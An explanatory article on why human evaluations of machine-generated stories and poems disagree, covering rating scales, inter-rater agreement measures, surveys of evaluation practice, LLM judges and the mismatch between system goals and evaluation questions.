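# Why human evaluations of machine-generated creative text lack consensus: rating scales, unclear goals and varying setups

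## What happens when people judge machine-written stories and poems?

Creative text generation is the use of machines to produce text whose value is at least partly aesthetic, such as stories, poems, jokes and song lyrics. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces it to 1960, when a program named SAGA II put together short Western playlets by choosing at random among a few plot branches its author had prepared. At about the same time, the linguist Joseph Grimes built a program that arranged stock folktale events in their proper order and output the result in simple English or Spanish. Current systems mostly use large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text.

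Researchers often assess generated text, or the system that produced it, with a human evaluation, a study in which people called raters read the text and judge it. An early example is the evaluation of JAPE, a 1990s program that wrote punning riddles ("What do you call a weird market? A bizarre bazaar"). Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, describe how JAPE's makers had 120 children aged eight to eleven read its riddles, riddles from joke books, and control items that had the form of a riddle but no joke. For each item, the children said whether it was a joke and how funny they found it.

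The judges recognised JAPE's riddles as jokes and found them funnier than the controls. They generally found human-written riddles from joke books funnier still, but the riddle they rated highest was one of JAPE's. How well JAPE appears to have done therefore depends on which comparison one reports.

### Why there is no answer key

A program can check some kinds of generated text. A weather report is right or wrong about the wind, and a translation should resemble one by a professional. BLEU, the best-known automatic score, relies on this kind of resemblance. It measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text written by a person. If the task is to write a poem about snow, BLEU gives a perfect score to a copy of the reference poem and a score near zero to a better poem in different words. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) start from this problem in *Evaluation Framework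 for AI Creativity*, arguing that scores that depend on a reference text miss the subjective side of creativity.

*Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) gives a more exact account, sorting the qualities that evaluations measure into three types. Grammaticality is a matter of correctness, because a text is fully grammatical when it contains no grammatical errors. Clarity is a matter of goodness, because people can say which of two texts is clearer but not, in general, when a text is as clear as possible. The third type, called features, has no fixed good end, so being funny is a merit in a story but a fault in a nursing report.

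Few of the qualities that readers value in a poem are matters of correctness. Even the value of fluency, which usually makes a text better, can depend on the kind of poem. A program that writes expressionist poetry, for example, might do better to be less fluent.

Researchers now also use language models to judge generated text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1 per cent of them used an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. By 2025 the share was 46 per cent, while the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent. Dialogue, translation, summarisation and question answering account for 78 per cent of the papers, so the figures are weak evidence about poetry. Human raters are still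 needed to check whether the models' judgements match those of readers, but only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers made that check.

### Two research communities

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. A typical NLP paper proposes a method and reports that it scores higher than earlier ones. Computational creativity is a smaller field that draws on psychology, cognitive science and the arts as well as artificial intelligence. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) gives Wiggins's definition, under which the field covers any task that people would call creative if a human performed it. Its work is more exploratory. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021), a survey of practice in both communities, describes computational creativity researchers as not trying to beat earlier systems' scores.

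In 2018, Gatt and Krahmer saw little interaction between the two groups, though they thought each had a lot to learn from the other. The groups' different habits also affect how they evaluate systems. A researcher who has to show that one system beats another needs a number that ranks them. Someone who has built a program that writes with a person may care more about what the collaboration was like. In *Evaluating Creativity in Computational Co-Creative Systems*, Karimi, Grace and colleagues (2018) found that evaluations of such programs focus on the user's experience. They propose four questions for comparing evaluations: who judges, what they judge, when and how.

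### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a small team has just finished the second version of a program that writes eight-line poems on any subject the user names. The team, its poems and its numbers are invented, but real teams face the same decisions.

An evaluation begins with a purpose, such as finding out whether the new version of a poetry program writes more original poems than the old one. Another team with the same two programs might want to know whether readers accept the output as poetry at all, or whether people enjoy using the program. These are all reasonable questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

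The team then has each version write 200 poems, and a script draws 20 from each set at random. A colleague would rather pick the best 20 by hand, because real users throw the bad ones away. Random drawing measures what the program typically does, while picking by hand measures what it can do with a human editor. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form on which researchers can record each decision of this kind, includes both options, as well as random drawing that keeps the sample representative in some respect, such as length.

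The quality that the team wants to measure is originality. Researchers call this the criterion. The team could have chosen a neighbouring one, such as surprise, without changing its purpose much. Either way a criterion is not yet something a rater can answer. For that the team has to write a question, and several will do:

- "How original is this poem?" leaves each rater to decide what counts as original.
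- "Have you read a poem like this before?" is easier to answer, but the answer depends on how much poetry the rater has read.
- "Does this poem say anything unexpected about its subject?" is narrower, and a poem of pure nonsense might do rather well on it.

Gatt and Krahmer say that evaluation holds back work on creative text partly because the "right" question is hard to find. What the results measure also depends on how the question is worded. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) advise anyone classifying a published evaluation to look at the criterion's name, its definition and the question or instructions given to raters. If these do not match, the question or instructions take priority, because they show what the raters actually evaluated. Readers often cannot apply this rule because the question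 is missing from the report. A survey of 468 human evaluations, which Belz and colleagues cite in their 2020 classification, found that about two thirds of the reports left it out.

The team settles on the question "How original is this poem?" and chooses a rating scale, a fixed set of ordered answers for judging one text at a time. Here the scale runs from 1 ("not at all original") to 5 ("very original"). The team could instead have offered a yes-or-no choice or a slider, or used a pairwise comparison, asking which of two poems, one old and one new, is more original. A pairwise comparison would suit a study that already aims to compare texts, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar point out that if both texts are bad, one still comes out as the better one.

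The team recruits crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, and has five of them rate each poem. Three published poets or a broad public would also be reasonable choices. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study that deliberately included people with varying experience of AI and let them read each story in English or Italian. The language models translated their own stories, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written ones, so anyone who chose Italian judged the human stories in machine translation.

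Details like this belong to the setup, which is everything about an evaluation besides the criterion and the scale: the texts, their selection and order, the instructions, the number of raters, what the raters know and when they give their judgments. Sathya and colleagues collected immediate and reflective judgments of stories in a study with 115 readers. Reflection substantially changed the ratings and how much the readers agreed with one another.

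The team now has 100 ratings for each version, five for each of 20 poems, and has to summarise them.

| Rating | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The new version has the higher average rating, but the old version has more top ratings, 30 to none. The new version suits a user who wants poems that are consistently fairly original, while the old one suits a user who will accept many dull poems to get a few striking ones.

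The team concludes that the new version produces more original poems. The more cautious conclusion is only that certain crowd workers, asked one question about 20 poems from each version, gave the new version a higher average rating. A bolder conclusion, that the program is more creative, would assume that originality is most of creativity and that 20 poems represent everything the program might write.

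This small study could be carried out in 128 ways even if there were only two defensible options each for its purpose, poems, criterion, question, answer format, raters and summary. The real number is much larger. In 2020, Belz and colleagues needed 18 properties to specify an evaluation fully, and most of these had more than two possible values.

### Agreement beyond chance

A careful team checks how often its raters agreed about the same texts before trusting an average. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which they agreed, but it can mislead badly. Artstein gives an extreme example in which two people search a scientific text of over 19,000 words for mentions of genes changing their names. Each marks about 200 words, with no overlap, yet their agreement is 98 per cent because neither of them marked the rest of the text.

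Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say that two raters answer yes or no to whether each of 20 poems is original:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Rater A: no | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 14 poems out of 20, a raw agreement of 0.70. But each of them says yes to three quarters of the poems. If they handed out their answers at random in those proportions, both would say yes with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both would say no with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Chance alone therefore gives an expected agreement of 0.625. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

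κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these raters' kappa of 0.20 is low. They agreed least on the "no" answers. Each rater judged five poems unoriginal, but only two of those poems were the same. Had they agreed on seven yeses and seven noes, and split the other six as before, raw agreement would still be 0.70, but kappa would be 0.40. Because kappa depends on how the answers are distributed, it is worth asking for the table as well as the coefficient.

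Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to ordered scales, where 4 versus 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think that such weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, though they find their values even harder to interpret. Some researchers instead report an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. Researchers can't tell from any of these numbers alone why raters disagreed, because carelessness, a vague question and a real difference in taste can all produce a kappa of 0.20.

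### Three kinds of missing consensus

The complaint that human evaluation of creative text lacks consensus can refer to three problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar surveyed papers from 2020 and found no agreed way to run an evaluation, despite several earlier attempts at guidelines. Liu and colleagues, however, argue against pursuing one general benchmark for "narrative quality" and would prefer better measures of a narrative's individual attributes.

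Raters disagree about texts, and they could continue to disagree even if every laboratory used the same questionnaire. When raters do agree perfectly, the question they were asked may still be badly chosen.

Studies reach different conclusions, sometimes about the same system. In 2020 Hämäläinen, Alnajjar and others twice evaluated a program that turns generated poems in standard Finnish into dialect, with ten poems and five raters for each item. In the first test, raters scored the versions on five-point scales for qualities such as understandability and imagery, and standard Finnish scored highest on every one. In the second, raters saw the two versions side by side and chose which one they associated with various words. They more often linked the dialect version with originality, creativity and being like a poem. The answer format and the criteria both changed between the tests, so either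 could have reversed the result. The experimenters also suspected that familiarity affected the scores, because poems in the first test scored lower the further their dialect was from standard Finnish.

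## How common is the five-point survey, and what else do researchers use?

The first of the two Finnish dialect tests was a questionnaire with five-point scales. This is the most common way of evaluating creative text, though Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found it in only nine of the 23 papers from 2020 that they looked at. The other 14 used longer or shorter scales, comparisons, open-ended questions, measurements of how quickly people understood a text and, in one case, theatre critics.

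### The 23 papers

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar took 12 papers from the 2020 International Conference on Computational Creativity (ICCC) and 11 from the 2020 International Conference on Natural Language Generation (INLG). From ICCC, they included every paper on language generation that had a human evaluation, leaving out work on music and other media. They applied a looser rule to INLG, excluding papers on turning data into purely factual text and keeping those on open-ended tasks whose output could show some creativity.

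For each paper, they recorded the task, the qualities raters judged, the reasons for choosing those qualities (most papers gave none) and the form of the answers. They also noted the number of raters and texts, whether the raters were experts, and what the researchers did with the results.

Their main table yields the counts below. A paper that used several formats appears in several rows.

| Answer format | Papers |
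|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 9 |
| Four-point scale | 2 |
| Three-point scale | 1 |
| Seven-point scale | 1 |
| Continuous slider | 1 |
| Ranking systems or picking the preferred output | 4 |
| Linking words to one of two texts | 1 |
| Picking the topic that best suits a text | 1 |
| Guessing whether a person wrote the text | 1 |
| Other yes/no questions and labels | 3 |
| Checklist of errors | 1 |
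| Open-ended questions or comments | 3 |
| Timing users and counting their errors | 1 |
| Critics' reviews | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

Fourteen papers used a numbered scale or a slider, four more relied on comparisons between outputs, and five used neither. The survey is inconsistent about which paper used a seven-point scale. In the text, it is a paper on puns, which is also listed under five points. In the table, it is a paper on quests for text adventure games. The counts above follow the table because it is internally consistent.

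The five-point scale is about equally common in the two communities, with five of the 12 ICCC papers and four of the 11 INLG papers using it. The three papers with three- or four-point scales are all by Mendes and Oliveira, and all are about headlines.

Some rarer formats measure different things from a rating scale. One team let three people use a songwriting tool freely, then asked them open-ended questions about whether it helped them express themselves. Another put its system on stage with improvising actors and relied on critics' reviews of the shows. A third asked 34 people to identify objects in a virtual environment from generated descriptions, and measured how long they took and how many errors they made.

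The makers of a rap-lyric generator had raters score verses on five-point scales, then guess which of two verses a person had written, and then judge whether individual verses were written by a person. The last two tasks are versions of the Turing test, which measures whether people can tell machine output from human work more often than chance. According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), such tests are the one area of text generation where comparisons are still more common than ratings.

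Only the rap paper and the dialect paper ran more than one separate evaluation. For the other 21 papers, there is no way to know whether a different format would have changed the result, as it may have for the Finnish poems.

### How many raters, how many texts

The papers report between 2 and 154 raters and between 2 and 250 texts. These ranges are a bit misleading, because some papers give the total number of raters and others the number per text. The 154 raters, for example, shared 250 images with generated descriptions, and each could rate at most 30. In at least 13 of the 23 papers, no more than five people judged any one item. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar point out that researchers in fields with longer survey traditions would consider three to five people too few even for a qualitative study.

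Studies with similar formats differed widely in how many raters and texts they used. The adventure-game paper had 15 people for each game but tested only two room layouts. A paper on six-word stories had 14 readers for each of 15 stories, or 210 answers to each question. A paper on changing the style of a text had six readers for each of 250 samples, or 1,500 answers. Having more readers per text makes the rating of that text more reliable, while having more texts gives a better idea of what the program usually produces. A mean score on a five-point scale doesn't show how many readers or texts were used.

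Only three papers used expert raters, for improvised dialogue, rap lyrics and generated reviews of scientific papers, and none had more than four experts. The improvised theatre paper mixed professional critics with an ordinary audience. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar mark each paper's raters as expert or not, but they don't say how they defined an expert.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also looked for papers in which researchers had learned from the ratings how to improve their system, and found none. The researchers reported the scores and, if they had compared several systems, which one had won. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar make a partial exception for the dialect paper, which they wrote with colleagues, because its two tests contradicted each other. That taught them something about evaluation, but not how to generate better dialect poems.

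This is probably the most uncomfortable finding in the survey, but it's hard to blame the five-point scale, because the papers with open-ended questions and free comments did no better. The survey also covers only what researchers published, and some may have fixed their programs after seeing the ratings without reporting it.

### Was 2020 typical?

Nine of the 23 papers used five-point scales, which is weak evidence about a whole field. The 23 papers all come from one year and two conferences, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true share of papers with five-point scales could be anywhere from about 22 to 59 per cent. The survey also leaves out papers with no human evaluation, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar name three from ICCC 2020 that had no evaluation of any kind.

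Several of the INLG tasks, such as answering questions, describing charts and identifying objects in a virtual room, are hardly creative either. Counting only the 12 ICCC papers and the two INLG papers on rap lyrics and livelier headlines raises the share that used a five-point scale only slightly, from 39 per cent to 43 per cent (six of 14).

A larger survey gives a similar picture for text generation in general. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, searched all 578 papers from INLG and its European sister workshop between 2000 and 2019, and found human evaluations in 165. They counted each criterion separately, which gave 478 evaluations:

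| How raters answered | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored outputs one at a time | 207 | 43% |
| Compared outputs | 72 | 15% |
| Agreed or disagreed with a statement | 48 | 10% |
| Sorted outputs into classes | 38 | 8% |
| Carried out a task with the output | 35 | 7% |
| Other or unclear | 78 | 16% |

The 207 include scales of every length, so the five-point scale must account for less than 43 per cent. Counting by criterion also gives questionnaires more weight, because a team that asks about six qualities on one form adds six times as much to the total as a team that asks for one overall preference.

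Howcroft and colleagues tested how reliably researchers could extract this information; Hämäläinen and Alnajjar do not report a similar test. Nine of Howcroft's team independently coded the same ten papers using written guidelines. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27 for how raters had answered and 0.39 for the type of scale or other instrument. When pairs settled on a joint answer first, alpha rose to 0.47 and 0.51, which is still modest. Papers often don't make it clear how the evaluation was done. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar had the same trouble with the paper on scientific reviews, where they could only guess from the percentages that raters had answered yes or no. Any count of formats, including theirs, could shift by a paper or two if someone else did the coding.

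The use of five-point scales is older than either survey. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the subject, describes rating scales and rankings as the standard techniques by 2010. Researchers often call any numbered rating scale a Likert scale, though strictly the term means a score summed over several agree-or-disagree questions about one attitude. According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, the earliest shared tasks in text generation (competitions in which several teams tackle the same problem) used continuous scales because their organisers worried that raters might not see the steps on a numbered scale as equal. Researchers writing up their own systems mostly chose numbered scales, usually with five points, and platforms that later tried to standardise human evaluation also adopted numbered ratings.

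### From 2020 to 2025

The closest thing to an update is a study by Yang and colleagues, which found that human evaluation became less common between 2020 and 2025 and that LLM judges overtook it. They began with all 14,171 main-conference papers from INLG and three large NLP conferences. They had three language models answer the same four questions about each paper, including whether it contained a human evaluation, and used a fourth model to check the answers. They then kept the papers on the 30 most common tasks that produce open-ended text.

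On a test set of 110 papers, the models' final answer about human evaluation matched the human coders' answer 90 per cent of the time, close to the 92 per cent agreement between two human coders. Almost all the models' mistakes were finding human evaluations where there were none, so the true shares may be slightly lower.

In a regression that adjusted for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to also report a human evaluation (95 per cent interval 1.16 to 1.41). LLM judges may still be replacing human readers across the field, since teams that take evaluation seriously may use both while others now use neither or only a model. The decline in human evaluation is also recent. After the same adjustments, 2025 was the only year that differed clearly from 2020, with human evaluation 0.86 times as likely, though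 the interval around that figure reaches 1.00.

The number of human evaluations has almost certainly gone up, even though a somewhat smaller share of papers now use them, because the literature has grown so much. Before Yang and colleagues narrowed the list of tasks, they counted 632 text-generation papers at these conferences in 2020 and 2,929 in 2025.

The study is less informative about stories and poems. It includes yearly trends only for its four largest tasks, none of which is creative writing, and it leaves out ICCC. Before narrowing its set of papers, the team counted 112 on story generation and 986 on question answering. Their initial list of 111 quality criteria did not include creativity. They added it after the word kept turning up in the papers, and counted 157 uses by human raters and LLM judges together, compared with 806 for fluency in human evaluations alone. Yang and colleagues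 also don't break down their human evaluations by scale length, so there is no proper update to the earlier figure of nine papers in 23.

### Formats in 2026

Recent papers on stories and poems illustrate which formats researchers use, but the examples below don't show how common each format is.

Researchers still use the five-point scale. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people scored 100 pieces of writing from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Researchers also use the scale when they generate stories for another purpose. In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) generated short narratives to help language models work out what kind of person or thing a phrase refers to, and had raters score the narratives on six qualities with five points each.

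Other teams chose other lengths:

- For *CLIN* (2026), five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts from 1 to 3 on six qualities.
- Nine students rated science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 for Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, which makes six possible answers.
- Sathya and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 for overall ratings. Each reader saw a single story and also judged 11 components of it.
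- The scale in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) runs from 1 to 12.

A score of 3 is therefore the best possible result in the first of these studies and close to the worst in the last.

Comparisons vary just as much. The simplest is a forced choice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories. For each pair, they chose a winner on five qualities, such as empathy and authenticity, and then an overall winner, with no ties allowed, for a total of 2,520 judgments. The five qualities come from the Psychological Depth Scale, which the researchers adapted for pairs.

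The screenwriters in *Rewarding Creativity* also picked the better of two stories, but had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers used their choices on 500 pairs to test whether an automatic scoring model's preferences matched theirs. The ratings from 1 to 12 come from a separate part of the study, where the researchers also counted how often the new system's stories beat those of its rivals.

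In some comparisons, raters judge which text is more like a reference, not which is better. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) describes a test in which people read the beginning of a story, then a continuation by a human writer, then two alternative continuations. They chose the alternative closest to the human version in suspense or humour, even if the other one was funnier or more gripping, and said how confident they were. The researchers collected 1,200 judgments on 120 pairs, an average of ten per pair. Raters for *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also saw a reference story and two candidates together, all written to the same prompt.

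Rating and comparing have become harder to tell apart. Besides its ratings from 1 to 5, the study of incremental instructions had a second test, in which raters compared 30 pairs of texts on a five-point preference scale. The midpoint of that scale means that neither text is better, rather than that one text is average. For *StoryAlign* (2026), English graduates gave each story its own score, but only after reading all the candidate continuations of the same premise, and they were told to make the scores reflect the differences between them. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) turned the Turing test into a rating scale. Readers rated how likely it was that a machine had written a poem, from "Very Unlikely" to "Very Likely", five times, each time using a different criterion, such as originality or the use of literary devices. Anyone repeating the 2021 survey would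 have to decide how to classify each of these methods.

The bigger change since 2020 may be in the purpose of human evaluation. In several of these papers, an LLM judge does most of the scoring and people check a small part of it. Li and colleagues gave their nine students the same five criteria and 0 to 5 scale that their LLM judge used, so they could compare the two sets of scores. The questionnaire in such a study has to suit both the LLM and the readers.

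Checking an LLM judge against human raters can reveal disagreements about particular qualities, even when both prefer the same system overall. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that develops premises for stories. An LLM judge scored 7,000 premises from seven sources on a scale from 0 to 100, and four people scored 80 premises from four of those sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Both ranked the new program first overall, although its lead among the human raters was only 3.30 to 3.20. They disagreed on how fascinating the premises were. The LLM gave the new program 87.8 and a set of Reddit writing prompts 82.3, while the four people slightly preferred the Reddit prompts, by 2.81 to 2.70.

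## What is the evaluation meant to find out?

A team can choose any of these formats without having decided what it wants to learn. A team that asks whether the output is good might want to know whether the program works as designed, whether readers enjoy the poems, whether the poems are creative, whether they could pass as human work, or whether they match a professional's.

Toivanen, Toivonen and colleagues describe a Finnish poem generator from 2012 in *Corpus-Based Generation of Content and Form in Poetry*. It is a good example because it is simple and other researchers later copied its evaluation. The user gives a topic, such as "snow", and the program looks up words that tend to appear in the same sentences as the topic in Finnish Wikipedia. It then takes a random passage, usually of old Finnish poetry, and replaces as many words as it can with the topic words, keeping the grammatical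 forms. It outputs the result if at least half the words are new. In a 1925 poem by Uuno Kailas, someone plays "in a big green park". In the program's version, on the topic of children's play, she plays "in a daring, daring whispering".

Twenty people, mostly university students, read 11 generated poems and 11 by human poets, without being told that a computer had written some of them. They said whether each text was a poem, then rated it from 1 to 5 on six points: how typical it was as a poem, how understandable it was, how good its language was, whether it evoked mental images, whether it evoked emotions, and how much they liked it. They accepted 81.5 per cent of the generated texts as poems and 90.4 per cent of the human ones. The human poems scored higher on all six points.

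### Five questions about one generator

The program was designed to write a grammatical poem about the user's topic. The language rating partly reflects grammar, but nobody asked the readers about the topic. Toivanen and colleagues thought that replacing half the words was probably enough for readers to notice the new topic, and left the effect of the number of replaced words to future research. A direct test would be to show readers a poem and four possible topics, and check whether they pick the real one much more than a quarter of the time. High imagery scores don't show that readers can recognize the topic. Even the language score is hard to credit to the program, which took its sentence structure from the poets.

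If the goal is enjoyment, the obvious evidence is how much readers liked the texts, but ratings from students who read 22 texts in a row may not show how much other readers would enjoy them. Toivanen and colleagues also imagined a news service with a poem of the day. Its owners would want to know whether subscribers still opened the poem after a month. They couldn't predict this from accurate topics and good grammar, because a poem can have both and still be very dull.

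Whether the program is creative depends on the definition. Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Toivanen and colleagues considered some of the output creative, partly because readers found certain poems untypical but still liked them. However, a reader who doesn't have Kailas's poem at hand can't tell how much of the new one is his. Readers would need to see the source to judge novelty, or the researchers would need to measure the overlap. Asking whether readers liked a poem can't replace this, because ratings of creativity and enjoyment can diverge.

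The readers behind the 81.5 per cent figure were deciding whether a text was a poem, not who wrote it, so the figure is not the result of a Turing test. They also rejected almost a tenth of the human poems. Researchers who want to know whether the output passes as human have to ask readers who wrote it. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, a tutorial for people who build creative software, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) consider a Turing test suitable only for systems designed to produce human-like work. The Finnish program would also have an unfair advantage in such a test, since up to half the words in each poem are still the original poet's.

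Passing as human is easier than matching a professional, because most people write bad poetry. The human poems in this study came from a collection that includes Edith Södergran and Eino Leino, so the comparison was demanding, and the program's poems scored lower. Equal scores would have shown only that these students couldn't separate the two groups on these six points. A stronger test would use readers who can tell a fine poem from a competent one, and poems written to the same brief, as some later studies of language models and professional writers do.

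### The Great Misalignment Problem

The Finnish team built a program to write about a topic but didn't ask raters about the topic. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021), in *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods*, argue that such mismatches are widespread. They compare a paper's problem definition, its method and its human evaluation. In their example, a poem generator takes meter and rhyme into account, but raters judge its fluency and "poeticness". Poeticness is relevant to poetry, but these ratings don't show whether the generator succeeded at meter and rhyme.

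To see how common this was, they searched the abstracts of the main 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for words suggesting human evaluation. They put the 79 matches in random order and took the first ten that actually included a human evaluation, leaving out papers whose main contribution was an automatic metric.

| What they checked | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
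| Paper defines its problem | 4 |
| Method fits the definition | 3 |
| Evaluation fits the definition | 1 |
| Evaluation fits the method | 2 |
| Evaluation fits the general topic | 4 |

Only one paper passed every check, and it was a study of attention, a component of neural networks, rather than an attempt to solve a language task.

A paper without a definition automatically fails the second and third checks, which accounts for six of the nine failures. The check on evaluation and method doesn't depend on a definition, so it's probably more informative. Only two papers passed it.

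With only one of the ten papers fully aligned, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. This suggests that most such papers at ACL 2020 were misaligned by this standard, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how many. The sample is even weaker evidence about creative text. Eight of the ten papers dealt with text generation, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar kept all except the aligned paper anonymous, so it isn't clear how many involved stories or poems. The anonymity also prevents anyone else from checking their judgments. They call for a larger sample.

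They go further and say that misaligned evaluations can't be reproducible, because they measure something other than what the researchers modelled. This seems wrong, since a second group of raters could give the same answers to the same irrelevant question. *Shaer* (2026) presents an Arabic poem generator that controls meter. Three raters scored its poems for coherence, meaning, fluency and poeticness, but not for meter. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.90), and other raters might well agree with them, but the scores would still be no evidence that the control of meter works. Meter follows rules, so it's reasonable to let software check it, provided that someone runs the check.

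*Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) matches its evaluation more closely to the task, at least for its LLM judge. The researchers gave the judge the meter, theme and rhetorical devices each poem was supposed to have, so it could score the poem against the request.

### Criteria without reasons

Researchers who haven't defined a goal still need a source for their criteria. Of the 23 papers in the survey by Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 15 gave no reason for the qualities they asked about, and the improvised theatre project had no questions at all. Three others cited earlier research. The remaining four gave their own reasons. For example, the adventure-game paper took its criteria from Boden's theory.

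Citing an earlier study justifies an evaluation method only if that study gave a good reason for using it. Two of the three papers, one on Finnish dialect poems and one on poems in the style of Emily Dickinson, borrowed the six Finnish questions that Toivanen and colleagues used in 2012. Toivanen and colleagues explain that they asked people because poetry has a human audience, and they mention that many earlier studies had people judge aesthetic appeal and grammar, but they don't explain why they chose these six questions. The third paper, on dialogue, borrowed one of three tests from an earlier study, which hadn't justified the test either.

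*Modern French Poetry Generation with RoBERTa and GPT-2* (2022) uses the same six questions to evaluate a program that starts each poem from four keywords. Crowd workers judged 20 of the program's poems, and the paper justifies the questions by listing others who had used them. Again, none of the questions was about the keywords. The paper ends by calling for more robust evaluation to find out why the poems scored high on some questions and low on others.

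Reusing questions makes studies easier to compare. But these questions suited a program that ignored rhyme and rhythm, and a team whose program handles both would need at least one more question.

### The missed steak

Even a question on the right subject can be too broad. In their survey, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar give the example of the pun "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak". Researchers could ask whether it is funny or, more specifically, whether it is funny because "missed steak" sounds like "mistake".

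Suppose ten people read the line and seven find it funny. Four of the seven enjoy the pun, and the other three don't notice it but like seeing vegetarians teased. The program scores seven out of ten on the broad question and four on the narrow one. If the programmers built it to find phrases that sound alike, four is the better measure, while seven is more useful to someone who just wants to make people laugh.

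The narrow question explains the joke, so a reader who missed the pun will see it and may say yes. A "no" is also ambiguous, because the reader may have missed the pun or may have noticed it and disliked it. It would be safer to ask whether the line is funny, then what makes it funny, and mention the pun only after that.

Concrete questions can also be too hard. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2019), in *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing*, tested a program that alters existing poems and keeps the versions that score best on measures of sound, meaning, imagery and metaphor. They turned these measures into 13 questions and statements, for example that a certain verse was positive or that certain words could be metaphors. Five people judged each of 30 poems and could answer "I don't know". They gave that answer about 80 per cent of the time on the statements about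 how the poem's words grouped by meaning. Five of the first 15 recruits gave up because the task took too long.

The exercise did reveal a problem that the programmers could fix and that a rating of 3.4 for "sound" would not have shown. The program found consonance wherever two words had the same consonants in the same places, as in the Finnish words *jo* and *ja*, but readers often didn't hear any.

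In a separate test of preference, ten readers compared ten pairs of poems, each with one poem by the original program and one by a neural network trained on its output. Only about half of the network's poems had met the original program's standards in an automatic check. Readers still preferred the network's poems more often, and the original program didn't win a majority for any pair. Ten pairs are not many, but the result suggests that a program can meet its designers' standards without pleasing readers.

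### Fixing the goal first

Based on their survey, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar advise researchers to define the system's goals as precisely as possible and derive the evaluation questions from them. They were following Jordanous (2012), whose *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* examined 75 papers on supposedly creative programs in art, music, storytelling and other fields. Researchers had evaluated the creativity of only a third of the programs. They more often assessed the quality of the output, and sometimes confused quality with creativity.

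Jordanous's procedure, known as SPECS, has three steps:

1. Say what creativity means in general, and which aspects of it matter most in the field in question.
2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

For the Finnish generator, a team might decide that creativity means novelty and value, and that in poetry a fresh image matters more than a plausible one. One standard could then be that the poem departs from its source, which a program can check by counting shared words and phrases. Another could be that the poem contains a striking image, which the team might test by asking readers the next day what they remember.

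Jordanous strongly recommends defining creativity by a set of 14 components, including originality, value, domain competence and dealing with uncertainty, though she doesn't insist on a particular definition. She derived the components from 694 words that appear unusually often in academic writing on creativity. When she tested her procedure on four programs that improvise music, it gave more detailed feedback than the other methods she tried. People who had to rate the programs' creativity without a definition found it difficult.

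The freedom to choose a definition is also a weakness, because a team can pick the one that makes its program look best. Jordanous makes this complaint about a rival set of criteria, whose users can adjust the weights. Her remedy is to make researchers state and justify their choices, which lets readers object but doesn't stop a team from choosing a definition that favors its program. SPECS also assumes that the team wants to measure creativity, so it doesn't suit a team that only wants poems people enjoy.

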